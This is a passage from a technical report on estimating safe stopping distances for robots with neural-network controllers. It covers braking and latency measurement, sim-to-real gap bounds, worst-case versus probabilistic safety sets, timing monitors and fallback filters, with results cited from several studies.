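For the robot in the example, engineers could test braking 600 times on each type of floor it will use and take the lowest deceleration. If this is 4 m/s², they can be 95% confident that at least 99.5% of stops under the same conditions will be at least that strong. A worst-case claim also needs a physical reason, such as a lower limit on the floor's friction. The measurement should start when the brakes receive the command, or D will include part of the latency twice.

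A single bound for all states may be too cautious where the model is accurate. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, train a neural network that gives a separate bound on the sim-to-real gap for each state and command. To cover points between the samples, they add an allowance based on how quickly the gap and the network's output can change.

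For a simulated wheeled robot, the network's bound was at most 11 cm per step, but the largest term in the allowance, calculated from the published values, is 17 cm. The total of 28 cm is almost as much as the 30 cm the robot can travel along one axis in a step, so a bound that holds everywhere can be too loose to be useful. The gap measured was between a simple model and a detailed simulator, so the gap between the simulator and a real robot would have to be added.

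### Calibrating the sensor

To find the position error e, engineers compare the robot's distance estimates with true distances from a more accurate reference system. Suppose they record 999 errors, and the 990th smallest is 0.1 m. A new error recorded under the same conditions is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it is at most 0.1 m with at least 99% probability. This guarantee no longer applies if the light or the type of obstacle changes.

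The robot also has to measure its speed. On the middle computer, underestimating the speed by 0.1 m/s makes D 12 cm too short.

A position allowance cannot cover an obstacle that the robot fails to detect. The driving network in *FALCON* marked as occupied only about 43% of the space that pedestrians took up, so it could deliver every output on time and still miss a person. The 2.5 m in the example must therefore be a distance within which the robot reliably detects obstacles.

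### Worst-case and probabilistic bounds

D covers the worst case, in which an obstacle appears just after an image is taken, the computation takes its maximum time, the controller accelerates fully, the brakes are at their weakest and the position error is at its largest. With the middle computer, the robot needs 2.55 m to stop in this case. It needs 1.37 m if the obstacle appears midway between two images, the latency is 80 ms, the speed is steady, the brakes work normally and the position is exact.

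A robot that always allows for a rare coincidence may be too slow to be useful, which is the best argument for probabilistic bounds. The best argument for worst-case bounds is that they hold even if nobody knows how likely the errors are or whether they occur together. If the five conditions were independent and each had a probability of 1%, all five would coincide once in 10 billion cases. But causes of failure can be linked, as they were for the robot arm with the moved camera, which may make the true probability far higher.

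*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) compares the sizes of the two kinds of set for nine simulated systems with random disturbances. A system that starts in the probabilistic set has at least an 80% probability of staying within its constraints forever. This guarantee depends on sampled disturbances and holds with 99.9% confidence.

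For all nine systems, the probabilistic set was 1.1 to 4.3 times as large as the larger of two worst-case sets. The median share of the constraint set covered was 65% for the worst-case set and 89% for the probabilistic set. The difference was biggest in a system where the worst-case set covered 10% and the probabilistic set 43%. That system's disturbance could be as large as 1 but had a standard deviation of only 0.07, so the worst-case set had to allow for disturbances that would practically never occur.

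An 80% chance of staying safe would be unacceptable for most robots, and a much higher one requires far more data. The method bounds the chance of an unfavourable step by ε and needs at least

M = (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m + 1)

disturbance samples, where 1 − δ is the confidence and m the number of coefficients in the function that describes the set. With δ = 0.001 and 15 coefficients, about 1,500 samples are enough for ε = 3%. For ε = one in a million, the method needs 46 million.

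The probabilistic set also depends on a worst-case set. Wu and colleagues show that the system will probably reach a worst-case set within a limited number of steps, after which it stays safe forever. They also prove that if no worst-case set exists, the probability of staying safe forever is zero from every state. Their systems had known dynamics, no delay and no learned controllers, so the size ratios do not apply to the robot in the example.

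Exact worst-case sets are not a realistic goal for neural-network controllers. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a system controlled by a neural network will reach a given set of states, even if the machine being controlled is trivial. The formula for D avoids this problem because it uses only a limit on the acceleration the network can command.

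D can combine worst-case and probabilistic bounds. For example, a timer could enforce the bound on reaction time, while the bound on position error holds with 99% probability. The robot's overall guarantee is then probabilistic rather than worst-case.

### What to estimate again after a change

Changing a part of the robot changes some of the inputs to the formula for D, but not the formula itself. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) extends this idea to more complex systems by leaving the bounds in a safety proof as parameters, which the controller can fill in and refine while it runs.

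| What changes | Always estimate again | Also check |
|---|---|---|
| Computer or its software | P and L | Position error and detection range, if the network's calculations become less precise; braking, if the weight changes |
| Sensor | Detection range, position error, P and L | Computing time, if the images are larger |
| Network | P and L | Position error and detection range, if the filter uses the network's output |

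A software change can affect timing as much as a new processor. In *RAMS* (2026), the lowest latency on a Jetson Orin under heavy load was 3.41 ms with one program for running neural networks and 127.52 ms with another. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026) reports that starting networks from the GPU instead of the CPU reduced jitter by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4.

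A new computer can also change what the network detects, which a new timing measurement would not reveal. Small processors often use 8-bit numbers to save time and memory. On the FPGA in *FALCON*, this lowered the network's overall accuracy score only from 32.2 to 29.9, but its score for bicycles fell from 11.5 to 5.5.

A camera adds both latency and position error. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a total latency of about 40 ms for a robot arm, including 30 ms from the cameras to the computer and 5 ms for inference. Changing the lens can make the old calibration useless even if the timing stays the same. In *FALCON*, slight blur cut the accuracy score from 28.9 to 13.8 without changing the amount of computing.

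Two networks with the same average speed can have very different slowest cycles. Que and colleagues compared SparseOcc, whose workload depends on the image, with OPUS, whose workload is fixed. On the same type of processor, the slowest cycle took 2.75 times as long as the median cycle with SparseOcc and 1.11 times as long with OPUS.

If the filter has its own sensor and processor, changing the controller may hardly affect safety. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) reports simplifying a robot arm's controller so that it ran in 177 ms instead of 343 ms, with the same network weights. With the filter on, the arm collided with a moving hazard in 22.4% of simulated runs before the change and 22.9% after. Task success fell by about 4 percentage points. With collisions in more than 20% of runs, the filter was far from keeping the arm in a safe set in either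 case.

### When a bound is broken

A monitor can brake the robot when a command is late, so that a slow computation causes an unnecessary stop instead of a collision. Passing the filter's check on an image guarantees that the robot can stop if it starts braking within ρ. The monitor can therefore use a timer to apply the brakes when that time runs out, unless a command based on a later image has already taken effect.

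The timer must work even when the main computer is overloaded. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* requires a driving system to detect when it is about to miss a deadline and to guarantee that its fail-safe runs. The timer in *FALCON* is a program on the main processor, and it acted as much as 10.2 ms late. That delay would add 5 cm to D on the middle computer. Que and colleagues suggest moving the timer into the chip's circuits.

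When their system misses a deadline, it resends the previous output, marked as old. This output cannot show an obstacle that first appeared in the delayed image, so the robot's filter would have to treat the image as lost. On the middle computer, one lost image raises the reaction time to 420 ms and D to 3.38 m.

Weak brakes are harder to deal with, because the robot detects them only when it brakes. If they deliver 3 m/s² instead of 4 m/s², the robot with the middle computer can need another 52 cm to stop. By then it may be too late to stop, but the robot could still steer around the obstacle.

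Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Library CBF*, describe a filter that looks for such alternatives. It simulates several fallback manoeuvres at once and discards those that would hit a known obstacle. It then picks the remaining manoeuvre that leaves the controller the widest choice of commands. If none is left, it switches to an emergency control rule. They tested the filter on simulated cars that suddenly lost grip, among other cases.

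The filter guarantees safety only for the simulated period, unless each manoeuvre ends in a state known to be safe. It also assumes that the obstacle map already allows for perception errors. Kim and colleagues leave that task to other methods, such as statistical calibration.

After a bound fails, the robot should use a more cautious value until engineers have found the cause. With braking of 3 m/s², this lowers the middle computer's top speed from 2.95 to 2.58 m/s. The monitor should also count how often each bound fails. If a latency limit fails once in a million cycles and the failures are independent, the chance of three failures in an hour is about two in a million, so three failures would be strong evidence that the estimate was wrong.

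### Studies of one controller on several computers

A limited search of preprints up to early December 2026 found no study that computes safe sets for one learned controller on several computers. Similarly, the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that most public evidence on learned driving controllers comes from benchmarks, not formal guarantees.

*RTPolicy* (2026) reports some of the necessary measurements for a two-armed robot. The same controller had a latency of 11 ms on an RTX 4090, 19 ms on an RDK S600, 87 ms on an RDK S100 and 143 ms on a Jetson Orin NX, using the faster of two number formats on each. In a block-stacking task on the RTX 4090, it succeeded in 94% of trials with ten updates a second, 88% with five and 70% with two. The paper gives no upper limit on the latency and no set of safe states, so these results don't establish where the robot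 is safe.

In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) come closer to computing safe sets. They trained very small networks to balance a pole on a cart and to fly a quadrotor, sending 50 or 100 commands a second. They then searched in simulation for the largest set of starting states from which the failure rate was at most 1%, with 99% confidence. They trained separate networks for the two rates, so the results don't show how a network's safe set changes when it runs on a different computer.

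Some networks worked alone, and others corrected a conventional controller's commands. All the correcting networks for the quadrotor passed the statistical check in simulation. But when Cao and colleagues flew the best one for each of the two command rates on a real quadrotor, both crashed. They attribute the crashes mainly to differences between the real quadrotor and the model on which the conventional controller was based.
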